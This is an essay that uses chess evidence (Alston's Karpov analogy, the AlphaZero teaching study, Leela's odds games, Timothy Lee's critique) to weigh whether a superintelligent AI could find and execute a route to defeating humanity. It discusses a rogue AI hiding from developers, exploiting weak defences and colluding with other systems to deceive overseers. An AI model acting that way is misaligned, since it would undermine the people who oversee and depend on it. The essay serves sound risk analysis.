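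Rowe gave a different reply in the same year as Wykstra's paper. According to *Rowe's Defense of the Evidential POE (Response to Wykstra)* (2014), he held that God's existence doesn't by itself imply that God's reasons would be beyond our knowledge. That claim is a further assumption that has to be defended.

Rowe's reply also applies to AI. Even an AI far cleverer than we are might beat us in a way we could see. A grandmaster who could win by a deep sacrifice will usually take the queen that a novice has left undefended. If our defences are poor, a superintelligence might have a route so crude that an ordinary security consultant could find it. The people most worried about our defences therefore have a reason to think d is fairly high.

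### A novice watching Karpov

William Alston took Wykstra's side in a 1991 paper, *The Inductive Argument from Evil and the Human Cognitive Condition*. He listed the limits that make us poor judges of whether God has a reason for something. We lack data, and the matter may be too complex for us. We can't easily tell what is possible, and we don't know the full range of possibilities or of things worth having. We are also bad at weighing very large goods and evils against each other. Most of these limits apply equally to a search for routes.

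Alston also compared us to a chess novice who can't see why Anatoly Karpov, the former world champion, made a certain move. The novice isn't entitled to conclude that Karpov had no good reason for it.

The main objection to this comparison is that the novice already knows that Karpov exists, wants to win and has beaten nearly everybody. The debate about evil is over whether any such player exists, so neither side may assume an answer.

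The objection applies differently to AI. Someone who asks whether a superintelligence could defeat us has granted, for the sake of argument, that it exists and is highly capable, but not that it has a way to win. Karpov can't force a win from a drawn endgame, however good his reasons for each move, and a novice who wants to know whether the endgame is drawn has to study the position.

One of Alston's limits, our ignorance of the full range of possibilities, has a long history in science. Kyle Stanford argued in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that fitted their evidence and that later scientists accepted. He calls these theories unconceived alternatives.

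Charles Darwin, for example, supposed that all parts of a parent's body throw off tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and pass to the offspring. He doesn't seem to have considered that parent and child might be alike because the same hereditary material built both. If Darwin could overlook that, a committee can overlook a route, even one that relies only on known science.

Still, his cousin Francis Galton proposed a theory of that other kind within about a decade, so d is higher for a whole profession over many years than for its best member. Scientists also had a harder task than people looking for routes, because they had to find the one correct theory, while any one working route is enough to show that defeat is possible.

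### "Therefore, it'll be fine"

Some people start from the same ignorance and make the opposite mistake. In March 2023 Scott Alexander gave it a name, in a reply to an essay by the economist Tyler Cowen that was attracting a lot of attention. (*AI risks* (2023), a blog post from the same week, begins with a list of responses, including Noah Smith's broad agreement with Cowen and Cowen's own answer to Alexander.)

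Cowen (2023), reprinted in The Free Press as *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, points out that nobody at the beginning of printing or fossil fuels had much idea what they would lead to. He thinks people can imperfectly predict the short-term effects of a radical technology, but not the effects after that. So when someone predicts a high risk of extinction from AI, he recommends responding with "radical agnosticism" rather than arguing on that person's terms. Radical agnosticism treats every specific scenario, including extinction, as pretty unlikely.

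Cowen also suspects that the pessimists' method is biased. Destroying is easier than creating, so stories of destruction are easier to tell. People who try to reason out the future from scratch will therefore become gloomier the longer they continue.

He has reasons for going ahead besides ignorance. He imagines a reader asking whether he would step into a plane if he were radically uncertain that it could land safely. He answers that there is no "ongoing stasis" to choose instead. In his view, the decades without radical technological change are ending anyway, so we will face the uncertainty whatever we do and might as well get something in return. AI could help with other existential risks. He expects no international agreement to work, and if somebody is going to lead in AI, he would prefer the Americans. He supports alignment work and has funded some.

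Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (MR is Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution). The fallacy is to reason from "The situation is completely uncertain" to "Therefore, it'll be fine." Alexander says he has trouble working out the strong version of Cowen's argument, so he tries out a few possibilities.

Perhaps Cowen means that very few things have ever threatened to kill everyone, so we should assume AI won't either. Alexander asks what we would say if astronomers spotted a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching the Earth. Nobody would call it safe just because no starship has killed us before. People can also choose whichever past record suits them. Humans have made perhaps a hundred major inventions since agriculture, and none wiped us out, which suggests a risk of about 0%. But by Alexander's count, a more intelligent species has succeeded an earlier one about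 a dozen times in our own ancestry and wiped it out each time, which suggests a risk of about 100%.

Or perhaps Cowen means that extinction is only one of many possibilities. The aliens might be missionaries, or scientists, or in need of uranium, or long dead. If we listed a hundred such stories and gave each the same probability, the one in which they kill us would get 1%, and listing another hundred would halve that. Alexander replies that there is no reason to think the stories are equally likely or equally specific.

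The remaining version is that we should treat any claim nobody can prove as having no chance of being true. Alexander recalls that early in the coronavirus pandemic, some doctors said there was no evidence that the virus spread between people, when they meant that nobody had done a study.

These are good answers, but none of them deals with the plane. When Cowen claims that the calm is ending anyway, he isn't inferring safety from uncertainty. A person could accept his claim and still put the chance of extinction at 33%, Alexander's own figure. The claim needs a different reply, for example that some kinds of change are much easier to survive than others.

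Alexander makes a mistake of his own when he says that someone totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. A person who knew nothing about the future of AI would then give 50% to extinction, 50% to a golden age and 50% to nothing much changing, which adds up to 150%. This is the same problem with dividing up the possibilities that he found in the story of the hundred alien missions.

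A commenter on Zvi Mowshowitz's *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* draws the better conclusion that if we were radically uncertain about how safe AI is, optimists would be more pessimistic and pessimists more optimistic. This applies to people who use the chess analogy, as it did to Vinge's wall.

In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) find arguments from ignorance common enough to give them their own category, "We Are Unsure About Something, Thus Don't Worry". One such argument is that research on AI safety is a waste of time because we don't understand consciousness or morality. They respond sensibly that we can sometimes prepare for things that are hard to predict. Their reply to the sceptic who says that an AI catastrophe requires a long series of ifs is less convincing. They call this incorrect because AI is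 already harmful and will become more so, but that doesn't show that any of the ifs will come true.

Cowen's remark about gloomy stories implies that f is high. Suppose people would tell a convincing story of destruction 90% of the time if a route existed and 80% of the time if none did. Hearing such a story should then raise someone's estimate that a route exists only from 50% to 53%. This is a good reason to give a vivid scenario little weight, but not to feel safe.

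### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

To apply this, we need a rough idea of how large d is. Chess can help a little, because people can study a superhuman player's methods and see how far the best humans are from understanding them. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) studied whether AlphaZero, the Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, used ideas that human experts lack, and whether humans could learn them.

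AlphaZero uses a neural network to guide a search through possible continuations. The researchers compared the continuation it chose in a position with inferior ones from the same search. They looked for a pattern in the network's internal activity that was stronger in the chosen continuation at every step. Each such pattern was a candidate concept, meaning a unit of useful knowledge that might explain the plan. To concentrate on advanced ideas, they used only positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move.

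This produced many candidates, including familiar ideas and patterns that applied to only one position. So the team checked whether each concept could help another player, an earlier version of AlphaZero's network. In positions illustrating the concept, this version picked the same move as the finished program less than 20% of the time. The team trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others, which eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. After 50 rounds of training on the concepts that passed, the earlier version reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 100,000 rounds of self-play.

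Next the researchers checked for novelty. They fed the network 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from top-level human games, and kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it better from the network's activity on the AlphaZero positions than on the human ones. That eliminated 27.1% of the remaining concepts. About 17 of every thousand candidates would have survived both stages.

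The AlphaZero games also produced slightly more varied activity in the network, although the positions themselves were no more varied. In one late layer, the activity varied along 8,269 independent dimensions for the AlphaZero games and 7,857 for the human games. Schut and colleagues take this as a hint that AlphaZero's games contain something that human games don't. The difference is only about 5%, which suggests that the two sets of games largely overlap and AlphaZero's contain a little extra.

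Finally, four of the world's top grandmasters tried to find the best moves in positions built around the surviving concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's choices and tried again. All four found more of AlphaZero's moves the second time, and their comments indicated that they understood and appreciated its plans. In one position, most players would capture a pawn with a rook and continue attacking on the king's side. AlphaZero instead withdrew its queen to the back row to regroup its pieces on the other side, which was the only plan that kept its advantage.

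Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may have knowledge that humans lack but could grasp. The evidence that humans could grasp it is suggestive but not conclusive. The study tested only four players and compared each with his own earlier performance, so practice may account for some of the gain. The researchers had also selected the concepts for being teachable, so the experiment shows that people can learn some of AlphaZero's knowledge, but not how much. They also set aside another source of its strength, the amount it calculates, which nobody can teach to a human.

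The results before the lesson matter more for estimating d than the improvement after it. Some of the best players alive were looking at the right position and knew it contained something worth finding, but they still missed moves that they could appreciate once they had seen them. A person can therefore be fully able to understand a plan and still be unlikely to think of it.

The case for a higher d also starts from AlphaZero. In less than a day of training, without seeing any human games, it rediscovered openings that people had played for centuries. Its network computed many quantities that human players use, such as which side has more material, along with others that nobody could interpret. An expert can usually give reasons for and against one of its moves, even if he can't say why it was better than the alternatives. AlphaZero also lost 24 of 1,200 games against Stockfish.

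It also didn't overturn human chess. Grandmasters learned to advance their edge pawns a little more often and to worry a little less about giving up pawns to restrict the opponent. If the strongest player in a game mostly uses our ideas and applies them better, perhaps a superintelligence's methods would also look familiar, and experts would have a fair chance of thinking of them.

The obvious reply is that chess is much simpler than the real world. In noughts and crosses, perfect play is what a sensible adult would do. In chess, it is mostly familiar, with some surprises. In Go, which has far more possible positions, AlphaGo's 37th move in one of its games against the champion Lee Sedol astonished him and the commentators, and players still discuss it. If this trend continues outside games, we should expect more surprises there. But three games are weak evidence of a trend, and people have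 put much more effort and money into studying chemistry and logistics than Go, so fewer surprises may remain in those fields.

The rediscovery argument also shows less than it seems to, because it concerns kinds of method. A club player can predict quite accurately how Stockfish will beat her, but the prediction won't help her. It will probably control the centre, restrict her pieces, win some material and trade down to an endgame she can't hold.

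People have made predictions of that sort about AI for years, mostly involving hacking, persuasion, money or disease. They have found candidate routes, and even RAND's three sceptics came up with a physically possible means of extinction. But they haven't shown that any candidate would work from start to finish against people trying to stop it. That is much harder than finding a candidate, so they would be less likely to manage it even if a route existed, and their failure is therefore weaker evidence of safety.

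### Before, during and after

People who didn't foresee a method may still recognize it while it is happening, or understand it afterwards. The detection probability covers only foresight. Recognition matters for survival, because people who notice a plan halfway through may be able to stop it. Understanding a defeat afterwards is useful only if they get another chance.

An amateur chess player can't foresee how a master will beat him and may notice that he is losing only when it is too late, but he can follow the explanation afterwards. The grandmasters in the AlphaZero study were shown the moves they had failed to find, with no penalty for missing them. Lee Sedol, by contrast, had to work out what the 37th move was for while his clock was running.

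Outside games, some methods may be easier to recognize in use than to foresee, and others harder. Any AI acting on a large physical scale would need energy, and therefore mines, power stations, pipelines or solar panels, which are hard to hide even if nobody had guessed their purpose. A campaign of persuasion might look like ordinary politics until it had succeeded. Developers don't always recognize in time what their own systems are doing. In August 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported that some developers had been surprised by their own agents that year.

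An estimate of d should therefore treat different sorts of route separately. For routes that depend on undiscovered science, d is close to zero, so the failure to find one so far is only weak evidence of safety. For routes that use known technology against known defences, d could be substantial. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 60% chance that, if any routes exist, at least one is of the second sort, and that the searches so far had an even chance of finding such a route and showing that it would work. Her d is 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3, so the failure to find a route lowers her probability that one exists from 50% to 41%.

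These figures are guesses, but people could improve the second. They could hide workable plans of attack in realistic exercises, give experienced investigators the same information that real searchers have, and count how many plans they find. If the investigators found nine out of ten, her d would rise to 0.54, and an equally good search of the real world that found nothing would lower her estimate to 32%. Even a search that never missed a route of the second sort would lower it only to 29%. To go below that, she would have to become more confident that, if any routes exist, at least one relies on things people already know.

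## How large a head start makes up for weaker play

A player who can't foresee her opponent's plan may still beat him if he starts without his queen. In odds chess, the stronger player gives up one or more pieces before the first move so that two people of very different strength can have a real contest. The handicap is named after what is missing, as in queen odds or knight odds.

Odds chess is relevant to the dispute about AI because a rogue AI would not start on equal terms with humanity. People would own the armies, the power stations and probably the computers it ran on. If a large enough head start makes up for weaker play, then an amateur's hopeless chances against Stockfish in an even game are a poor guide to a conflict in which humanity starts so far ahead.

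### An amateur with an extra queen

titotal tried this against Stockfish 14 at the highest level that Lichess offers. With an extra queen, titotal won the first game and lost only one of ten, after carelessly giving the queen away.

titotal won by leaving nothing undefended, avoiding risky play, and exchanging pieces at every opportunity. On the usual scale, a pawn counts 1, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9, so titotal started with 39 points to Stockfish's 30, a lead of 30%. Once both sides have exchanged their knights and bishops, the count is 27 to 18, and the same nine points are a lead of 50%. The exchanges also remove the pieces that Stockfish needs to set traps.

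When Stockfish gave up two bishops instead, titotal won the second and fourth of four games. When it gave up only a rook, titotal lost about 20 games in a row before drawing one, and needed about 30 more to win one. That is a bigger jump in difficulty than the usual scale would suggest, since it values a rook at only one point less than two bishops. Stockfish won every game when it gave up only a knight.

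| Handicap | titotal's lead in points | titotal's win rate | Rating needed to do as well on level terms, by titotal's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rook | 14% | about 2% | about 2750 |
| Two bishops | 18% | about 50% | about 3549 |
| Queen | 30% | about 90% | about 3900 |

The samples are tiny, but the gap in results between two bishops and a rook is too wide to be luck. titotal attributes this to the rook being shut in its corner during the opening. Until it gets out, the amateur is in effect playing Stockfish with equal forces, and by then most of the lead has gone. An advantage that takes a long time to bring into play is therefore worth less than its size suggests.

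titotal drew a general conclusion from this, which is that there will always be some imbalance of resources at which the task is too difficult for any intelligence.

titotal admits that this settles little, and thinks humanity would need a numerical advantage far greater than 30%, because generals have often beaten larger armies and because hidden information, betrayal and new technology would all favour the cleverer side. But humanity's advantage could be enormous if people caught the AI early, while it still relied on them for electricity and servers.

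One reader replied that in strategy video games, human players reliably beat the computer at the higher difficulty settings, even though it gets a vast advantage in resources. This shows that a head start isn't always enough, as titotal had already found at rook odds. The example doesn't rule out that a larger head start would be enough, because the designers choose a bonus that a good player can overcome.

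The weaker side also has to know how to use what it has. As a child, titotal often lost to their father even when he played without his queen. The post quotes grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who estimates that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 Elo points to a player near the strength of an International Master (the title below grandmaster), about 600 to a player rated 1800, and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old, who will soon lose a piece too. If a conflict with AI were of a kind we had never practised, our armies and power stations might help us less than we expect.

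### Engines that expect mistakes

While losing at rook odds, titotal noticed that a human grandmaster might have been better than Stockfish at giving odds, because a grandmaster could set traps that an amateur would find difficult. An ordinary engine looks for the move that holds up best against strong replies, which works well in a level game. But an engine that starts a queen down will lose to strong replies whatever it plays, so this method does little to favor moves that a human would find hard to answer.

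Volunteers working on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, tried to build an engine that was good at giving odds. They began with an ordinary network and a setting called Contempt, which makes the program treat its opponent as weaker. *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (Leela Chess Zero, 2024) reports that play got worse as they removed more pieces. The network seemed to evaluate positions without bishops as if the bishops were still on the board.

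So they trained a network specially for odds games. Marcogio9 (2024) explains in *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* that the training games were knight-odds games between the original version and an engine that imitated strong human play, so the network could learn from the kinds of mistakes strong human players make.

Two matches at knight odds show roughly how much the training helped. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025), the grandmaster David Navara beat the untrained version in March 2024, with six wins, two losses and two draws. In December, Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost the same as Navara's, lost to the trained version, with one win, six losses and seven draws. In the games where the human had three minutes plus two seconds per move, Navara scored 75% and Liang 20%. By the Elo formula, that is a difference of about 430 points, but it is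 based on only sixteen games and two players.

The volunteers then changed how the program searches. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, reports that in queen-odds games against a fixed opponent, examining more positions per move improved the program's results up to a point and then worsened them. It won 23% of its games at 100 positions per move, 35% at 800, and 25% at 20,000.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. The program is choosing between a quiet move, which gives it a 20% chance of winning, and a trap. If the human answers the trap with the natural reply, the program's chance rises to 60%. If he finds the one correct reply, it falls to 5%. In a short search, the program spends 70% of its time on the natural reply because it hasn't yet found the flaw in it. In a longer search, it finds the flaw and shifts almost all its time to the correct reply. The trap now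 appears to give it only a 5% chance of winning, so it plays the quiet move and continues to lose slowly.

Joshi's method lets the search adjust the proportions of the opponent's replies only for a fixed number of visits, then freezes them. The program still searches its own moves as deeply as before. In the example it still gives the natural reply a weight of 70%, so it values the trap at 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 5%, or 43.5%, and plays it. With this change the win rate rose steadily with more search, from 37% at 100 positions to 58% at 800 and 82% at 20,000. Against humans online, Leela's odds versions gained about 150 Elo points.

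Some of the improvement doesn't depend on human weakness. One member of the computer chess forum TalkChess thought the odds engines relied on tricks that would probably work less well against other engines. Kaufman (2025) replied in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that whoever the opponent is, the side with less material should avoid equal exchanges, since it is better to be behind by 9 to 8 than by 5 to 4. The same arithmetic underlies titotal's example, in which the amateur beat Stockfish by exchanging pieces whenever possible. An engine trained for odds avoids such exchanges where it can.

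### What the best players scored

Kaufman runs the Leela odds programs on computers at home, and he has reported most of the results himself. He clearly wants the programs to do well, but they play on Lichess, where anyone can look up the games.

| Handicap | Time limit | Human side | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 3+2 | Fabiano Caruana | 0.5 out of 9 |
| Knight | 3+2 | Hikaru Nakamura | 2 out of 16 |
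| Knight | 60+30 | Joel Benjamin | 4.5 out of 8 |
| Rook | 3+2 | Hikaru Nakamura | 4.5 out of 14 |
| Rook | 90+30 | Club event in Jerusalem | 9 out of 31 |
| Queen for knight | 3+1 | Jeffery Xiong | 20 out of 34 |

Caruana was number two in the world when he played. Nakamura is among the strongest players alive at blitz, in which each side has a few minutes. He won the first of his sixteen games at knight odds but later lost ten in a row, and he scored 12.5% overall. Kaufman (2025) reports in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* that other players in the world's top 50 had scored 4% in 80 games against the same version of the engine, without winning any.

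Nakamura then said he would win easily at rook odds, while Kaufman thought the match would be a toss-up. Nakamura lost 9.5 to 4.5, even though he had the white pieces in eight of the fourteen games. Kaufman had also expected too much of the human, though by then he had watched this program play for more than a year. He has since argued that the usual piece values apply to endgames and mislead people about the start of a game, when he values a knight at about 3 points, a rook at 4 and a queen at 8.

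The strictest test was in Jerusalem on 29 November 2025. For decades, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*, an extra rook was obviously enough for a master to beat a superhuman program in a slow game. The players given rook odds were rated from 1900 to 2463. They had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move, and could win cash prizes for wins and draws. Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to twelve of them at once on one machine. It won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5, for a performance rating of 2321, which is roughly the standard of a FIDE Master, the title below International Master.

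The human winners had to play almost perfectly. Lichess rates the accuracy of a player's moves by comparing them with Stockfish's choices. Nobody won with less than 97%, and some players who scored 90 to 92% lost. Kaufman says that most of the losing moves were errors in complicated positions rather than obvious blunders. A master can usually work out such positions if he has enough time, but Leela kept them so complicated that sooner or later he overlooked something.

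In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to win a 30-game blitz match in which Leela started without its queen and the human without a knight. In the first 300 games, with three minutes per player and no added time, Leela scored over 86% against grandmasters and International Masters. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that after Kaufman added a second per move, only Xiong outscored Leela, by 20 to 14. The runner-up, Felix Xie, lost by 32 to 25. Leela had no network trained for this handicap and used one made for rook odds.

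Kaufman opened another challenge on 21 March, this time at two-knight odds and with no added time. He predicted that winning the prize would probably again take a player who had been rated above 2700 or was that strong at blitz, but said he could be wrong.

At full queen odds, according to Kaufman, a human now needs nearly the strength of an International Master, typically rated around 2400, to break even in blitz. titotal scored 90% against Stockfish at queen odds, which implies that a player rated about 720 would have broken even. Even if we generously deduct 600 points because blitz is harder for humans, the break-even point has risen by roughly a thousand points. This comparison is very rough, because it rests on ten games by one amateur who reported no time limit. But a player of titotal's strength would probably lose nearly every game against the engine Kaufman describes, even with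 the same extra queen.

### How much the clock matters

Most of Leela's startling wins were in blitz. One TalkChess member objected that such games don't prove anything because people make silly mistakes when short of time. Kaufman (2026), in *Queen for Knight challenge*, replied that titled players won't play long games for modest prizes, and that undetected cheating is a greater risk in slow games. He told readers to assume Leela would perform several hundred points lower at long time limits.

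Extra time mainly helps the human, because Leela plays quickly whatever the limit. At queen odds with one minute for the whole game, Leela won 338 games, drew 50 and lost 58 against players rated above 3000 on Lichess's scale for such games. According to Kaufman's posts in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025), the best players could come out ahead with two minutes for the game, or with one more second per move.

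Joel Benjamin, a former US champion rated 2473, won his match against Leela at knight odds, with two wins, one loss and five draws. He had an hour per game. Caruana, a far stronger player, lost 8.5 to 0.5 at the same handicap in blitz. Benjamin won the first two games of his match. After the third, the operators let Leela search 30,000 positions per move instead of 20,000, and it won one of the remaining five games and drew the others. Kaufman said the change in results might be a coincidence.

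He has also tried to measure the effect of time. At rook odds, Leela had a performance rating of 2909 in blitz against grandmasters from the world's top 50, compared with 2321 in the slow games in Jerusalem, so slow play helped the humans by about 600 points. That difference would turn an even match into one that the favourite wins by about 97 to 3.

The true figure may be smaller, because Leela's performance rating tends to rise with the strength of its opponents, and the blitz opponents averaged 2714 while the Jerusalem players averaged 2166. Kaufman explains that Leela often allows an early draw by repetition when the opening has gone well for the human. Weaker players accept the draw, while stronger ones play on and often lose. Against the titled players in Jerusalem, Leela performed at 2417, which would reduce the gap to about 490. Many of the Jerusalem players were teenagers, who are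 often stronger than their ratings, and correcting for this would reduce the gap further. Kaufman gives about 500 points as the usual estimate for ordinary chess, so the evidence that time matters more at odds is weak.

### Who keeps playing

By December 2025, Leela's odds programs had played more than a million games on Lichess. The sample is large, but the players chose when to start and stop. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a LessWrong post, plotted the results by handicap, rating and time limit. Its author suspected that the results overstated Leela's strength, having won somewhat more often than the graphs predicted.

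The author guessed that Leela's estimated ratings were too high by a couple of hundred points. One reason is that people who start winning consistently get bored or move to a smaller handicap, while those who keep losing keep playing. A single user with more than a thousand games caused a visible spike in the graph for the largest handicap. Leela also moves almost instantly, and people tend to copy its pace. A commenter added that people resign too readily because the games don't affect their ratings and Leela always accepts a rematch.

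Something similar may have affected the famous matches. Kaufman thinks Nakamura resigned some of his knight-odds games too early because, once he was well behind, he only cared about winning a second game. Kaufman guesses he might otherwise have lost 13 to 3 instead of 14 to 2, which hardly changes the result. The Jerusalem event avoided most of these problems by fixing the number of games and paying for results, and Leela still did very well there.

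People also improve with practice. Xiong had a losing record on his first day and said that many one-minute games against the full queen-odds program had helped him. The grandmaster David Paravyan played well over a hundred blitz games at knight odds before he won one. These players could lose many games while they learned, but humanity might not get another chance after losing to an AI.

### A threshold that moves

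titotal was right that a sufficient head start exists. One commenter on the LessWrong post, who had played perhaps fifteen ordinary games of chess, beat Leela within about ten attempts when it started without its bishops and knights. With only a queen and two rooks besides its king and pawns, Leela had little to set traps with. By the endgame it had so few possible moves that the commenter could check each one for danger. So Robert Miles's rule that nobody can expect to beat a superior opponent is false unless the two sides start on roughly equal terms.

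People who predict defeat can fairly point out that observers badly misjudged how large a head start the weaker player needed. Nearly everyone who guessed put it too low, including a world-class player who had just lost to the same program and the grandmaster who ran it. The one surprise in the other direction was Leela's performance rating of only 1743 at two-knight odds in Jerusalem, well below what Kaufman expected from its faster games. But it played only five games there, and three were against young players who were probably underrated.

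Stockfish was already far stronger than any human at ordinary chess when it lost to titotal, so that strength was a poor guide to how well an engine could play without a queen. Stockfish lacked training for that kind of game. Likewise, if a powerful AI fails to overcome a safeguard in a test, the failure shows only what that system could do with the training it had. A later system with different training might do much better, even if it was no more intelligent in general.

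Leela's threshold may move further. The LessWrong post predicts a moderate improvement, partly because the program learned from a model of strong players in general but could in principle study its opponent's past games. Kaufman wrote in December that a year of work had produced no better network for rook odds, but that changes to the search were still bringing rapid gains.

Critics can answer that Leela's success depended on conditions that a rogue AI might lack. Leela practised against a good imitation of its opponents, in a game its trainers could replay as often as they liked, and it did best against people with little time to think. An AI that had never practised against realistic defenders might be more like the Stockfish that titotal beat. A reader of titotal's post would reply that an AI that had absorbed most of the world's information would start with a large advantage. How well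 such knowledge substitutes for practice is an open question, and Leela's results don't answer it because Leela did practise.

We can't tell from any of this what would correspond to a queen in a conflict between humans and an AI. Even in chess, estimates of a queen's value vary enormously. The extra queen raised titotal's performance against Stockfish by about 2,800 Elo points, but a queen is worth only about 630 on the scale that Leela Chess Zero uses for its trained network. Those estimates come from games that people played with the queen missing, and nobody has comparable data for an army, a power grid or control of the off switch.

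## Which features of chess carry over to the world

Starting Stockfish without its queen changes the position but not the rest of the game. Both players still have complete information about the position and the rules, and choose their moves by thinking alone, without dice or outside help. Wars, elections and research programmes are not like this. The journalist Timothy B. Lee gives the fullest account of the differences in *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, his 2025 review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for Understanding AI. Lee takes the prospect of superhuman AI seriously, but he thinks the weakest step in the book's argument is the one from superhuman intelligence to the power to kill everyone.

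### Hidden information, unknown rules and luck

Chess is a game of perfect information, meaning both players always know the exact state of the board. Generals rarely know where all the enemy's troops are, and Lee quotes the military saying that no plan survives contact with the enemy. But hidden information hasn't protected human players in other games. Programs have beaten professionals at poker and learned to play Stratego, a board game in which players can't tell which of their opponent's pieces is which. Stratego's tree of possible games is 10^175 times larger than Go's, according to Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*.

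A poker program works with a fixed deck of 52 cards and can play millions of practice hands. In a war, however, one side may have a weapon that the other has never thought of. Such unknowns would handicap an AI as well as us. For instance, it might be unable to tell whether the power station it was about to attack was real or part of a test.

A reader of Lee's review added that chess players know all the rules in advance, can tell when the game is over, and can judge fairly easily who is ahead. People who predict defeat would answer with the air conditioner example, arguing that the more laws of nature we don't know, the more a cleverer side can discover. That is a fair answer if the contest lasts long enough for that side to make the discoveries and use them.

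Chess also involves very little luck, so the better player wins reliably. In a contest where chance decides most rounds, the cleverer side might win only 55% of them. If winning overall takes a majority of 101 rounds, that side has an 84% chance, which rises to 99.9% over 1,001 rounds. But if one lost round ends the contest, its chance of getting through all 101 is practically zero. Luck therefore protects people from an AI that has to hide from its developers and would be switched off after one slip, but it offers little protection from an AI that can survive its losses and make many small gains, for example by trading on financial markets.

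### What nobody can work out by thinking

A chess engine can test a plan by calculating what would follow, because the rules specify exactly what each move does. Biologists can't test a new drug this way. Lee argues that progress on many real problems depends less on brainpower than on the time and resources needed to try things out, and that even the smartest people are regularly surprised by their experiments.

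Yudkowsky and Soares expect much less delay. Lee quotes their guess that a superintelligence wouldn't need a week to "crack the secrets of DNA" and design genomes for new forms of life. He thinks this conflicts with their earlier chapters, where they argue that nobody can predict what AI training will produce. They say about evolution that "you can't predict the specifics no matter how clever you are". If some systems are too complex to predict, living cells may be among them, and a superintelligence would then have to experiment like everyone else.

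The two claims don't quite contradict each other. Nobody can predict exactly which trees will grow in an abandoned field, but a gardener can still plant an orchard. Similarly, someone who builds an organism on purpose can favor designs that behave predictably, whereas evolution did not select for predictability. But gardeners learned to grow orchards through many failed attempts.

The larger the share of the work that consists of experiments, the more they slow an AI down. Suppose a new weapon would take human scientists ten years, four spent thinking and six waiting for results. An AI that thought a thousand times faster would finish the thinking in a day and a half but would still need six years for the experiments. To finish in six months, it would have to cut the waiting to a twelfth by choosing better experiments, simulating some of them and running many at once. Running many at once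 would take laboratories and staff, which might attract attention.

Lee makes a similar point about wartime scientists. Enrico Fermi, Leo Szilard and Alan Turing helped the Allies win the Second World War, but none of them gained much political power. Their ideas were useful only because governments had the resources to enrich uranium and intercept messages, so Roosevelt and Churchill stayed in charge of people cleverer than themselves. But none of the scientists was trying to take over. The example shows that clever people don't come to rule without trying, but it leaves open how well a much cleverer agent would do if it tried.

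### Running a copy of the engine

Chess players are not allowed to ask for help during a game. Lee points out that someone who ignores this rule can easily avoid being humiliated by an engine by running a copy of it and playing whatever it recommends, which gives them about a 50/50 chance. He expects the first superhuman AI to be only slightly smarter than the smartest humans, and rival companies to catch up within months. So he asks whether the best AI will become dramatically smarter than "humans advised by the second-best AI".

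A chess player who uses a copy of the engine she is playing against has a 50/50 chance of winning. People with a copy of the AI they were fighting might do better than that, because they would also start with more resources. But the chess example assumes that the player can get a copy and that it will try to win for her, and either assumption might fail in a real conflict.

Anyone can download Stockfish, but a few companies control the most capable AI systems. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) suggests that in political campaigns, influence might go to whoever has the best access, or to the companies themselves, which can decide what positions their models will argue for. Getting a copy three months later helps everyone else only if the first system can't do anything irreversible in that time.

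Loyalty is a harder problem, because an exact copy of a rogue AI would have the same drives as the original, whereas Stockfish plays equally well for White and Black. Lee thinks people will probably still be able to change a copy's goals by giving it new instructions or further training. But if those methods worked reliably, the original wouldn't have gone rogue. This objection is strong for an exact copy and weaker for a system that another company trained differently. People could also ask several systems the same question and investigate any differences in their answers. That would expose a disloyal system unless all the systems told the same lie, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares worry about collusion.

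People can safely take some advice from an AI they don't trust, because they can check it. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), note that checking a solution is generally easier than finding it. If an AI proposes a software fix along with a proof that the fixed version is secure, a simple program can check the proof, but nobody can check a ten-year strategy that way.

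Suppose people would certainly lose unaided but would have a 50% chance of winning with a loyal copy. If they have an 80% chance of getting a copy in time, and a 50% chance that it is loyal, their overall chance of winning is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 20%. That is much better than an amateur's chance against Stockfish, but well below Lee's 50%.

Winning this way also has a drawback. According to Barak and Edelman, teams of humans and engines consistently beat engines playing alone in the 1990s and 2000s. They know of no major tournament for such teams since AlphaZero appeared, presumably because the human no longer adds anything. Someone who plays every move her engine recommends may win, but she isn't really the one playing. Similarly, if humanity could survive a rogue AI only by obeying another AI, it would have very little control, even with a powerful ally.

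### How near we are to the ceiling

A skill ceiling is the level beyond which playing better no longer improves the result. Any competent adult has reached it in tic-tac-toe, so no superintelligence could beat her. Chess seems to have a ceiling too. Top engines draw most of their games with each other from the normal starting position, and organizers of engine matches often use lopsided openings to get more decisive games. Some people think the best programs could already hold a perfect player to a draw. But a ceiling protects only players who are near it, and human champions are still far below that level.

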